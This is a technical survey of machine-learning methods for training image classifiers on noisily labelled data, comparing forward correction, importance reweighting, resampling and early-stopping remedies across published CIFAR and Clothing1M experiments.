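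Feng and colleagues describe the result of memorisation as a trade-off, because the rule can also turn correct labels into wrong predictions. In their example, the matrix rows for bird, dog and cat are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.34). The network predicts "bird" for the labels bird and dog, and "dog" for the label cat, so it never predicts "cat". With equally common classes, 43% of its predictions are right, compared with 41% without correction. In general, the correction can't lower this percentage when the classes are equally common and the photographs unambiguous. The percentage without correction is the average of the diagonal entries, and the correction replaces each of them with the largest entry in its column. If most of the photographs were cats, however, most of the network's predictions would be wrong.

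These percentages are for the training photographs. Feng and colleagues treat them as accuracy in general by assuming that the training set contains every possible input. Accuracy on new images is often much higher, because a network that has fitted one wrong label among many similar photographs may still classify a new one correctly. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, forward correction with the exact matrix still reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise after 200 epochs, only 0.9 points less than with early stopping. With 80% noise, the difference was 3.6 points. The accuracy lost to memorisation therefore depends on the noise level and the length of training.

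Forward correction slows memorisation because the gradient from a wrong label is small when the network confidently predicts another class. But this gradient never reaches zero, and the correctly labelled photographs no longer counteract it once the network fits them well. Feng and colleagues add that the gradient becomes very small near *any* confident prediction, so a network can also get stuck predicting the recorded label even when another class has a lower loss. For example, if the network has reached 99% for dog on a cat labelled dog in the 60% test, the gradient towards cat is 0.005.

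### What a network memorises under reweighting

Importance reweighting uses the loss $-w\log p_j$. If the weight $w$ is fixed and positive, this loss is lowest when $p_j = 1$, so fitting the recorded label always minimises it. The noise matrix affects only the size of the weight. A wrong label with a weight of 0.03 takes about thirty times as long to fit as one with a weight of 1, but a network that trains long enough fits both. If the network memorises every label in the 60% test, its predictions therefore match the true classes 70% of the time, the same as without correction.

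Reweighting removes a label from training only if its weight is exactly zero. Replacing negative weights with zero therefore has the second benefit of removing those labels. Resampling also leaves out many low-weight labels, because it draws examples in proportion to their weights.

Unlike a fixed weight, a weight that the network computes from its own predictions shrinks as the predicted probability of the label falls. The next table shows how strongly a dog label pushes up the dog logit, using the two-class rates of 30% and 10%. The fixed weight comes from a reference model that gives cat a probability of 0.95.

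| Model's probability of cat | No correction | Fixed weight of 0.15 | Model's own weight | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The network's own weights preserve its early belief better than the fixed weight does, whether that belief is correct (the photograph shows a cat) or mistaken (it shows a dog). The push is still towards the recorded label in every row, so these weights delay memorisation but don't prevent it.

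Importance weights can't undo memorisation, because a memorised label gets close to the maximum weight. The warm-up with another loss therefore has to last long enough for the network to recognise most photographs, but end before it fits the wrong labels.

If the transition matrix gives a label zero probability for examples of every other class, that label's weight is constant, so the network is not protected from memorising it when it is wrong. This is harmless when the matrix is right, because every such label is correct. If the matrix contains a zero where the true rate is 1%, the network learns those errors with no reduction in their weight.

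### Stopping early on held-out noisy labels

Networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit individual wrong labels, so the simplest remedy is to stop training early. Deciding when to stop does not require clean labels. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey hold out part of the noisy data and stop training when the network's accuracy on those noisy labels has not improved for ten epochs.

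For symmetric noise with a share $\eta$ of wrong labels and $K$ classes, they prove that

$$\text{noisy error} = \eta + \left(1 - \frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right)\times \text{clean error}.$$

The network with the lowest error on noisy labels therefore also has the lowest error on clean labels. They also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every set of candidate models. With 42% pair noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by its accuracy on noisy labels gave a tree 18 points less accurate than the best one. For neural networks trained on the same data, accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on clean labels peaked at almost the same epoch.

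Toner and Storkey tested the rule with six losses on ten noisy datasets. The table shows some of their results for forward correction, which used the exact matrix in these four cases. The figures are percentage accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and noise | Full training | Stopped on noisy labels | Stopped on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric | 86.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
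| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 54.4 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 89.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 64.5 | 66.7 | 67.4 |

Early stopping improved forward correction on seven of the ten datasets. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, it lowered accuracy by five points. Using clean labels to decide when to stop still lowered accuracy by four points, so most of the loss came from stopping after ten epochs without progress. Training for the full schedule, saving the network after every epoch and then choosing among the saved versions would avoid this.

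Noisy accuracy fails as a criterion when the noise changes a class's most common label. If 60% of cats are labelled dog, a network that recognises every cat matches only 40% of their labels, while one that classifies them all as dogs matches 60%. The forward loss still ranks the two networks correctly. Its expected value on a clear image of a cat is 0.67 if the network assigns probability 1 to cat and 0.75 if it assigns probability 1 to dog. The forward loss on held-out noisy labels is therefore a better score than noisy accuracy when the matrix is reliable. Toner and Storkey did not test it, but they speculate that a suitable corrected loss would extend early stopping to such noise.

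Held-out noisy labels become much less informative as noise increases. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, a perfect classifier agrees with only 20% of the recorded labels, and a one-point difference in noisy accuracy corresponds to a nine-point difference in clean accuracy. With 5,000 held-out labels, the standard error of a network's estimated clean accuracy is then about 5 points, compared with 1.6 points at 50% noise. Comparisons between epochs are more precise because every version of the network is scored on the same labels.

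Holding out labels for validation also leaves fewer for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this by counting how many training photographs change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns shared patterns and rises when it begins to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its other predictions. Their method, Label Wave, averages the count over several epochs and stops training when this average reaches its first minimum.

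On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and no correction, Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy. Ordinary early stopping reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30%. Yuan and colleagues found similar gains when they added Label Wave to six other methods for noisy labels, but forward correction and reweighting were not among them. Both corrections reduce the influence of wrong labels, so the rise in Label Wave's count may be harder to see. An alternative is to use held-out data to choose the number of epochs, then retrain on all the data for that many epochs.

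### A lower bound on the training loss

An unusually low training loss is a sign of memorisation. In the cat, dog and truck example, with equally common classes and no ambiguous photographs, a network that predicts every clean posterior exactly has an expected forward loss of 0.42, while one that memorises every label reaches 0.17.

In *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, Toner and Storkey use this gap to prevent memorisation. They replace the average loss of each batch with

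$$\left|\,\text{average forward loss} - B\,\right|,$$

where $B$ is the lowest loss that a network should be able to reach honestly. Above $B$, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the gradient changes sign, and each step partly undoes what the network has learned until the loss is back at $B$.

Their formula for $B$ needs only the overall share of wrong labels, $\eta$. It assumes that the noise is symmetric and that no input is ambiguous:

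$$B = -(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta) - \eta\log\frac{\eta}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, $B$ is 1.55. The table shows accuracy in percent for forward correction with and without the bound.

| Dataset and noise | Forward | Forward with bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 40% | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 40% | 43.7 | 50.2 |
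| CIFAR-100, asymmetric, 20% | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric, 40% | 41.4 | 43.8 |

The bound helps most under heavy symmetric noise. Among noise patterns with the same share of wrong labels, symmetric noise gives the highest $B$, so using the symmetric formula for any other pattern stops training too soon. If all the errors of a class go to one other class, the right bound at 40% noise is 0.67, less than half of what the formula gives. If $T$ is already available for forward correction, a better bound is the average of $-\sum_j T_{ij}\log T_{ij}$ over the rows, weighted by how common each class is. For the cat, dog and truck matrix, this gives the correct bound of 0.42, while the symmetric formula gives 0.57.

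Ambiguous photographs cause the opposite error because they raise the loss of even an ideal network. Toner and Storkey warn that the bound may be insufficient for fields such as medicine, where true classes are often uncertain. The bound also restricts only the average loss, so a network can satisfy it while memorising some wrong labels and fitting other examples too loosely.

The bound does not apply to reweighting. With correct weights, the average weighted loss equals the clean loss, which can reach zero without the model memorising wrong labels when the classes are unambiguous, so it has no lower bound above zero. If the weights come from the model itself, a low weighted loss may only mean that the weights have shrunk.

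### Pretrained features, mixup and more labels

Some training methods can also make a network less able to memorise wrong labels. Feng and colleagues first pretrained a network on images without labels, so that it learned useful features before training on any wrong labels. They then added forward correction and mixup. Mixup blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions. Because the blends keep changing, the network rarely trains on the same input twice, which makes it harder to memorise the label of a particular photograph.

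One version, feature-enhanced correction (FEC), freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. For ten classes, the classifier has about 5,000 trainable parameters, far too few to fit 50,000 labels individually. Joint-enhanced correction (JEC) trains the whole network. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of both versions with that of plain forward correction and DivideMix, a method discussed below that doesn't use a noise matrix.

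| Dataset and noise | Forward | FEC (frozen) | JEC (trained) | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 86.8 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 79.8 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 80% | 63.3 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 90% | 42.9 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 40% | 87.2 | 80.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 46.6 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
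| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 90% | 10.2 | 44.1 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| Clothing1M | 69.8 | 61.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

(If 90% of CIFAR-10 labels were really wrong and evenly spread, they would contain no information about the class. An accuracy of 82.5% is possible only if the noise replaces 90% of the labels with a random class that may be the true one, which leaves 81% wrong.)

Freezing the features makes accuracy depend little on the noise level, but it limits the accuracy the model can reach. On CIFAR-10, FEC loses less than 6 points between 20% and 90% symmetric noise, while JEC loses 27. On Clothing1M, the frozen features were evidently a poor fit, and FEC scored 8 points lower than plain forward correction. These results favour training the whole network up to about 50% noise and freezing the features when the noise is much heavier.

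Most of the gain at 90% noise probably comes from the pretrained features. When Zhang and colleagues added mixup to forward correction with early stopping, without pretraining, accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. It is less clear how much the correction itself contributes, because the table has no row for the same features and mixup without correction. In a separate test with a linear classifier on pretrained features, Feng and colleagues found that forward correction clearly improved accuracy at high noise levels and improved the predicted probabilities more consistently. Freezing the network should also limit memorisation with reweighting, since having few trainable parameters limits it under any loss.

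Collecting more labels for each photograph directly addresses the cause of memorisation. If one annotator calls an animal a cat and another calls it a dog, the forward loss under the two-class rates is lowest at a cat probability of 0.67 rather than at certainty. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily.

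### A margin for the more plausible class

The reverse posterior, which forward correction already computes, can serve as a warning sign for every label. For the photograph with predictions (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the label dog, it is (0.63, 0.36, 0.01), so the model considers cat more likely than dog even after taking the label into account. Forward correction nevertheless raises the score of dog. Selective Posterior Margin Regularization (SPMR), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, adds a term that pushes the other way:

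1. Find the class with the highest reverse posterior. If it is the recorded label, add nothing.
2. Otherwise, compute the gap between the two highest entries, here 0.63 − 0.36 = 0.28 before rounding.
3. Check whether the logit of the leading class exceeds every other logit by a set margin. If it does not, raise it and lower its strongest competitor, with a force proportional to the gap.

With a margin of 2, the term is active for this photograph because the cat logit is only 1.67 above the dog logit. The gap in step 2 keeps the term weak when two explanations are almost equally plausible. The matrix determines how much disagreement the method requires. A dog label conflicts with a prediction of cat only when cat is more than 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as probable as dog. A truck label never conflicts with cat, because the matrix assigns zero probability to annotators labelling a cat as a truck.

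SPMR starts after a 40-epoch warm-up and reaches full strength over the next 20 epochs. Zhang and colleagues compared it with several other remedies using the exact matrix and the same network, with five runs each. The table shows mean accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% |
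|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, full training | 89.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 54.7 | 24.9 |
| Forward, early stopping | 90.0 | 72.0 | 88.0 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| Forward, loss bound | 90.4 | 71.7 | – | 55.8 | 27.4 |
| Forward, mixup and early stopping | 90.9 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| SPMR | 91.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Early stopping and the loss bound gave nearly the same results, so the choice between them can depend on convenience. SPMR did best in every column and increased training time by only 6.4%. However, Zhang and colleagues used one stopping epoch for all five columns, chosen with 1,000 clean images on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise. Choosing the epoch separately for each dataset might have narrowed SPMR's lead over early stopping. They tuned the strength of SPMR on the same images, so all these results come from a setting with some clean labels.

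The method can also reinforce the model's mistakes, much as self-computed weights do, and a poor matrix makes this more likely. The share of the extra term's total push that went to wrong classes was 3.2% with the exact matrix, 5.1% with a matrix from *Dual T* and 6.8% with one from the anchor-point estimator. SPMR still improved accuracy with estimated matrices, for example from 66.7% to 71.6% with *Dual T* on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. On human labels for CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.4 points.

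SPMR doesn't guarantee that the minimiser is the clean posterior. Even if the model's prediction of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) is already correct, dog labels on such photographs still push the model towards cat whenever the margin is active, and no other label counteracts this. The model's probabilities will then be too confident, so SPMR is better suited to predicting the right class than to estimating accurate probabilities.

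### Comparison with sample selection

Sample selection tries to find the wrong labels and keep them out of training. DivideMix, which Li, Socher and Hoi introduced in 2020, trains two networks, and each divides the examples by loss for the other to train on. Examples with a low loss probably have the right labels. DivideMix discards the labels of those with a high loss but keeps the photographs as unlabelled data. It requires no noise matrix.

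Feng and colleagues call their improved corrections fully competitive with methods such as DivideMix, but their results support this only under extreme noise. At 90% symmetric noise, FEC beat DivideMix by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on CIFAR-100. DivideMix was more accurate than both FEC and JEC in the other seven CIFAR settings, sometimes by 5 to 10 points, and it beat JEC by 2.5 points on Clothing1M. The comparison is also uneven, because FEC and JEC start from pretrained features, while DivideMix uses a second network and learns from unlabelled images.

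Baselines also differ between papers. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, plain forward correction scored 79.8% in Feng and colleagues' table and 89.1% in Zhang and colleagues'. This difference is larger than the gain from most of the remedies, so only comparisons within a single paper are informative.

Feng and colleagues compared forward correction and sample selection without these additions, giving forward correction the exact matrix and sample selection a perfect list of the correct labels. With one label per image, selection was more accurate. The difference shrank as they added labels, and forward correction's probabilities were clearly better calibrated. Perfect selection is unrealistic, though, because a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a difficult photograph.

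## Experiments that compare the two methods directly

Papers on noisy labels often change the network, the training schedule and the noise matrix at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Bae and colleagues separated the question of how to estimate the matrix from the question of how to use it. They kept the networks and the training the same and varied only the correction method and the source of the matrix.

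They added four kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: symmetric noise at 20% and 50%, and asymmetric noise at 20% and 40%. For each, they used the exact matrix and the matrices from five estimators (anchor points, *Dual T*, total variation, minimum volume and cycle consistency). This gave 48 settings, and they ran each method five times in each setting. They trained residual networks, with 34 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100, for 200 epochs with Adam. Their only measure against memorisation was to flip and crop the images randomly, and they did not use early stopping, weight decay or learning-rate decay.

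In the paper, the columns of $T$ correspond to the true classes, so its $Tp$ is written $T^\top p$ here. The paper's reweighting method computes the weights from the network being trained.

### Results with artificial noise

Each cell gives the mean accuracy in percent of forward correction, then of reweighting. The first table is for CIFAR-10.

| Source of the matrix | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Asymmetric, 20% | Asymmetric, 40% |
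|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 73.4 | 46.6 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| anchor points | 73.8 / 74.5 | 58.8 / 62.6 | 79.2 / 79.6 | 74.2 / 73.1 |
| *Dual T* | 79.9 / 80.6 | 71.8 / 74.1 | 82.9 / 82.5 | 77.7 / 77.9 |
| total variation | 74.0 / 73.7 | 50.4 / 48.5 | 78.1 / 77.3 | 71.6 / 70.2 |
| minimum volume | 74.1 / 74.2 | 46.1 / 50.6 | 78.8 / 78.6 | 69.5 / 70.4 |
| cycle consistency | 81.6 / 80.2 | failed / 57.0 | 82.8 / 78.1 | 54.3 / 70.6 |
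| exact | 76.7 / 76.2 | 57.4 / 58.6 | 75.0 / failed | 70.7 / failed |

The second is for CIFAR-100.

| Source of the matrix | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Asymmetric, 20% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 33.7 | 18.5 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| anchor points | 30.7 / 37.2 | 15.5 / 23.5 | 34.2 / 27.2 | 25.8 / 27.3 |
| *Dual T* | 35.2 / 38.5 | 23.4 / 12.0 | 38.3 / 38.5 | 28.4 / 24.0 |
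| total variation | 34.5 / 32.3 | 21.0 / 17.8 | 33.9 / 32.0 | 28.7 / 23.2 |
| minimum volume | 29.1 / 36.9 | 25.4 / 24.4 | 22.6 / 34.9 | 14.0 / 26.5 |
| cycle consistency | 39.9 / 37.8 | failed / 30.2 | 39.4 / 38.1 | 31.3 / 29.3 |
| exact | 34.3 / 35.0 | 22.0 / 21.8 | 35.8 / 21.3 | 31.9 / 21.6 |

If a failure counts as a loss, forward correction has the higher mean in 26 of the 48 settings and reweighting in 22. Reweighting leads in 14 of the 24 settings with symmetric noise, and forward correction leads in 16 of the 24 with asymmetric noise. With the exact matrix, forward correction leads in 6 of 8 settings.

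Most of these leads are small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods trained successfully in 44 settings, and in 24 of those the gap between them is smaller than the larger of their standard deviations. About 17 of the differences are significant at the 5% level in a t-test on the rounded figures, nine favouring forward correction and eight favouring reweighting.

Which method does better depends more on the source of the transition matrix than on the kind of noise. Forward correction does better in all eight settings with total variation, but reweighting does better in six of the eight with minimum volume. These two estimators and cycle consistency keep adjusting the matrix during training, so the two methods may end up with different matrices. The comparison is cleaner with the other three sources, which give a fixed matrix, and there reweighting does better in 13 settings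 and forward correction in 11.

### The runs that collapsed

Reweighting failed on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise when it used the exact matrix. This is the only case in which the methods can differ in theory and there is no estimation error. On CIFAR-100, reweighting's standard deviation was above 10 points in six settings.

The reported figures suggest that about 9 of the 30 reweighting runs in those six settings collapsed to chance accuracy, while the rest trained normally. With *Dual T* and 50% symmetric noise, reweighting had a mean of 12.0 and a standard deviation of 13.5. Three runs at 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes, and two at 28.5% would give exactly these numbers. The other five settings fit the same pattern, with one or two of the five runs at chance. Without the collapsed runs, reweighting would lead in two more settings, making the overall count 24 each.

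Forward correction was not fully stable either. With the exact matrix and 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, its standard deviation was 11.9, which would be consistent with four runs near 81% and one near 51%.

Bae and colleagues do not explain why reweighting failed with the exact matrix. One possible cause is a division of zero by zero. In the cat, dog and truck example, no cat carries the label truck. If the network is so certain an image shows a cat that the computer rounds the probability of truck to exactly zero, a truck label has a weight of 0/0. A single invalid weight makes the loss of the whole batch invalid. The next update then spreads the invalid values through the network, and its accuracy drops to chance.

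This is conjecture, but several results fit it. The exact asymmetric matrix contains many zeros, whereas the exact symmetric one contains none and caused no collapse. No run with the three estimators that adjust the matrix during training seems to have collapsed. Adding random noise to the loss, which should keep a network's predictions from becoming so confident, let reweighting reach 81.3% and 78.0% in the two settings where it had failed. Computing the weight from logarithms would avoid the problem.

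With 50% symmetric noise, forward correction failed on both datasets when its matrix came from the cycle-consistency estimator. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 10%, again chance level. The paper criticises this estimator because it pushes the product of two matrices without negative entries towards the identity. If the diagonal entries are also the largest, the product can equal the identity only when both matrices are the identity, so the estimator pulls the matrix towards no correction. That flaw would explain an accuracy near the 46.6% reached without correction, but not one of 10%. The lack of guards against memorisation is probably not the cause either, because an attempt to reproduce the estimator with its original training settings also produced no result at this noise level.

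### Why an estimated matrix beat the exact one

With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction reached 57.4% accuracy with the exact transition matrix and 71.8% with the *Dual T* estimate. An estimate cannot describe the noise better than the exact matrix, so its advantage must come from its effect on training.

Bae and colleagues investigated this by altering the exact matrix. They moved part of each diagonal entry to the other entries in equal shares, which amounts to assuming more noise than there is. The exact matrix did not give the highest accuracy. Across the five estimators, error in the matrix was only weakly related to accuracy, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.24 for forward correction.

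Memorisation is a plausible explanation. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 1% and another class 99%, with ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, forward correction with the exact matrix raises the recorded label's logit with a gradient of size 0.07. If the matrix assumes 70% noise, the gradient is only 0.03. Overestimating the noise therefore slows the fitting of wrong labels, and if the overestimate is symmetric, the predicted class doesn't change. The paper reports the size of *Dual T*'s error but not its direction, so it is unknown whether *Dual T* overestimated the noise here.

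The training settings also had a large effect. The next table shows forward correction with 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, first with settings that follow each estimator's original paper and then with the settings of the main experiment.

| Source of the matrix | Original settings | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| anchor points | 67.4 | 58.8 |
| *Dual T* | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| total variation | 76.6 | 50.4 |
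| minimum volume | 79.2 | 46.1 |

Minimum volume is best in the first column and worst in the second. Part of the drop for minimum volume and total variation comes from a different version of the network, which Bae and colleagues say can change accuracy by up to 5 points. Most of it probably comes from the lack of safeguards against memorisation, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that long training cancels the benefit of forward correction even with the exact matrix.

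The same caution applies to the comparison of the two corrections, which shows how they perform when little prevents memorisation. The paper does not repeat this comparison with the original settings. Stopping training early may change the ranking.

### Results with human labels

CIFAR-10N contains labels that Wei and colleagues collected from crowd workers for CIFAR-10. It includes the majority vote, three sets of single labels, and a "worst" version, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one. The "worst" labels are wrong for 40% of the images.

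For these labels and Clothing1M, Bae and colleagues added two estimators that allow a different matrix for each input. The part-based estimator forms each matrix by combining a few fixed ones. The other, BLTM, trains a second network to output a matrix for each image, using examples that a first network classifies with high confidence. The table again lists forward correction first, then reweighting.

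| Source of the matrix | Majority vote | First single label | Worst label | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 80.8 | 75.6 | 60.4 | 66.9 |
| anchor points | 79.6 / 80.7 | 76.1 / 75.8 | 64.5 / 63.9 | 67.1 / 66.8 |
| *Dual T* | 81.9 / 81.8 | 79.4 / 79.8 | 72.1 / 71.4 | 68.2 / 68.5 |
| total variation | 80.5 / 80.7 | 76.4 / 75.8 | 60.2 / 62.3 | 66.7 / 67.4 |
| minimum volume | 80.9 / 80.7 | 76.3 / 76.2 | 61.8 / 63.0 | 65.0 / 66.6 |
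| cycle consistency | 83.3 / 81.7 | 81.0 / 79.1 | 51.6 / 66.0 | 67.1 / 67.3 |
| part-based | 79.8 / 80.6 | 74.5 / 74.9 | 57.5 / 58.7 | 64.9 / failed |
| BLTM | 81.5 / 54.0 | 78.1 / 64.4 | 65.8 / 43.5 | 67.2 / 67.0 |

If cycle consistency and BLTM are excluded, forward correction and importance reweighting are within one point of each other in 21 of the 25 comparisons on CIFAR-10N. The choice of estimator makes a much larger difference. On the worst labels, switching from total variation to Dual T adds about 12 points to forward correction and 9 to reweighting.

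With cycle consistency, forward correction did better than reweighting by 1.6 to 3.2 points on the four cleaner versions, but reweighting did better by 14.4 points on the worst labels. The same reversal appeared with artificial asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where forward correction led at 20% noise and trailed by 16 points at 40%.

With BLTM, reweighting failed on all five versions of CIFAR-10N, with standard deviations between 27 and 34 points. These figures are roughly consistent with one to three collapsed runs out of five on each version. On Clothing1M, where training lasted only 10 epochs, reweighting did not fail with BLTM, but it did with the part-based estimator.

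### Resampling instead of reweighting

Bae and colleagues ran these experiments to test a third way of using the matrix, which they call RENT. It uses the importance weights to decide which examples to train on:

1. For each example in a batch, compute the usual weight $p_{\tilde y}/(T^\top p)_{\tilde y}$.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities.
3. Draw as many examples as the batch contains, with replacement. An example with a high weight may appear several times, and one with a low weight usually not at all.
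4. Train on the drawn examples with the ordinary loss.

Drawing examples according to their weights gives the same loss on average as reweighting, apart from the scaling within each batch. The weights only affect which examples are drawn, so the gradient cannot flow through them, which prevents a common programming mistake. On CIFAR-10, drawing the examples added less than 1% to the training time.

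RENT had a higher mean accuracy than forward correction in 42 of the 48 artificial settings, higher than reweighting in 46, and higher than both in 40. It reached 66.8% on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and the exact matrix, compared with 57.4% for forward correction and 58.6% for reweighting. Its lead was smaller with *Dual T* (74.6% against 71.8% and 74.1%). RENT reached 73.5% on the worst human labels with *Dual T* and 69.9% on Clothing1M.

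The paper gives several reasons for this advantage. It describes reweighting and resampling as two ends of a family of methods that draw random weights during training. The weights have the same mean across the family, but their spread ranges from zero in reweighting to a maximum in resampling. Increasing the spread leaves the mean weights just as wrong, but one of the paper's arguments is that it brings the weights closer to the correct ones. The paper measures this distance in units of the spread, so the distance shrinks only because the unit grows.

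The better argument is that random variation makes memorisation harder. Drawing with replacement from a batch of 128 examples leaves out about 37% of them even if all the weights are equal, and an example with a low weight is left out most of the time. Networks trained with RENT were also less confident in wrong labels than those trained with reweighting.

Another experiment by Bae and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept ordinary reweighting but added random noise to the loss for every class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with the exact matrix and the lowest noise setting they tried.

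| Noise in the labels | Reweighting | Reweighting with random noise in the loss | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Symmetric, 50% | 58.6 | 68.8 | 66.8 |
| Asymmetric, 20% | failed | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Asymmetric, 40% | failed | 78.0 | 78.4 |

Random noise alone thus produces nearly all of RENT's gain, but it is much harder to use because its level has to be tuned, which RENT does not require. With the *Dual T* matrix and 50% symmetric label noise, the same amount of random noise lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 48.2%.

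Discarding low-weight examples did not work. When the experimenters kept only examples with above-average weights and drew from those at random, accuracy in that setting was also 48.2%. They suggest that early in training the weights do not yet separate right labels from wrong ones. RENT still gives every example some chance of being drawn, so it can correct an early misjudgement later.

If RENT helps mainly by limiting memorisation, its advantage over forward correction should shrink when early stopping or weight decay already limits it. The paper reports 180 further runs per noise setting with different matrices, optimisers and network sizes, in which RENT beat forward correction between 56% and 96% of the time. Those runs did not vary the guards against memorisation. Ordinary guards can matter more than RENT. With the transition matrix estimated by minimum volume and 20% symmetric noise,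 forward correction with its original settings reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for RENT in the main experiment, although the networks differed slightly.

Drawing samples from the whole dataset instead of each batch raised RENT's CIFAR-10 accuracy with anchor points from 69.0% to 72.6% at 50% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 4.4%, so drawing within batches is the safer default.

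### Three student comparisons

Students at the University of Sydney have compared some of the same methods in course projects, using small datasets with three or four classes. Only the most recent project compares forward correction and reweighting under equal conditions.

*Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* trained the same two networks, a residual network and a simple fully connected one, ten times with each method. Two of the three datasets contain clothing images with known transition matrices, and the third contains CIFAR-10 images with an estimated matrix.

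| Dataset and network | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, forward | Accuracy, reweighting | Clean test loss, none / forward / reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 30% asymmetric, residual | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.13 |
| Clothing, 30% asymmetric, simple | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 0.50 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Clothing, 60% symmetric, residual | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 1.01 / 0.32 / 0.34 |
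| Clothing, 60% symmetric, simple | 88.8 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 1.03 / 0.30 / 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 0.51 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 65.3 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 0.95 / 0.97 / 0.98 |

Forward correction was more accurate in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 0.4 points. Only the gap in the first row is clearly larger than chance would explain. That row is for asymmetric noise and an exact matrix, where the two methods can differ in theory and forward correction is expected to do better.

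On the clothing data, both corrections cut the clean test loss by more than half but added at most 2.3 points of accuracy. Most of their benefit was therefore in the predicted probabilities, and comparing accuracy alone would not show it.

Díaz and Steele (2021), in *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels*, report about 60% accuracy for reweighting and 51% for forward correction on three CIFAR-10 classes. But they used an 18-layer residual network for reweighting and a small convolutional network for forward correction, so the choice of loss may not have caused the difference. On clothing images, where even simple networks do well, the two methods' accuracies were within about half a percentage point of each other.

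In the third project, *Analyze the Robustness of Classifiers under Label Noise*, Zeng, Xu and Tian (2023) compared reweighting with backward correction, not forward correction. On one clothing dataset, reweighting raised accuracy from 93.7% to 93.9%, while backward correction raised it from 84.6% to 89.1%. The two uncorrected networks should have been similar, but their accuracies differ by 9 points, more than either gain. The pseudocode for reweighting also multiplies the probabilities by the transposed matrix, although its true classes are in the rows.

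### Running a fair comparison on one's own data

Comparing the two methods is worthwhile when there are at least three classes with uneven errors, or when a separate reference model supplies the weights. Otherwise, the methods differ only in step size.

Both methods should use the same fixed noise transition matrix. If the matrix changes during training, one method may do better because of its matrix rather than its correction. The importance weights should be computed from logarithms, with no gradient flowing through the weights. Starting both methods from the same warmed-up network also helps, because reweighting needs a warm-up and would otherwise get extra training.

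Zhang and colleagues use paired runs, which are a good model for this comparison. Within each pair, the methods share the matrix, the noisy labels, the starting weights, the order of the data and the random changes to the images. The analysis uses the difference within each pair. Suppose five pairs give differences of 0.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 points. The mean is 0.58, with a standard error of 0.12. If the runs were unpaired and each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be 0.63, and the same mean difference could not be distinguished from zero.

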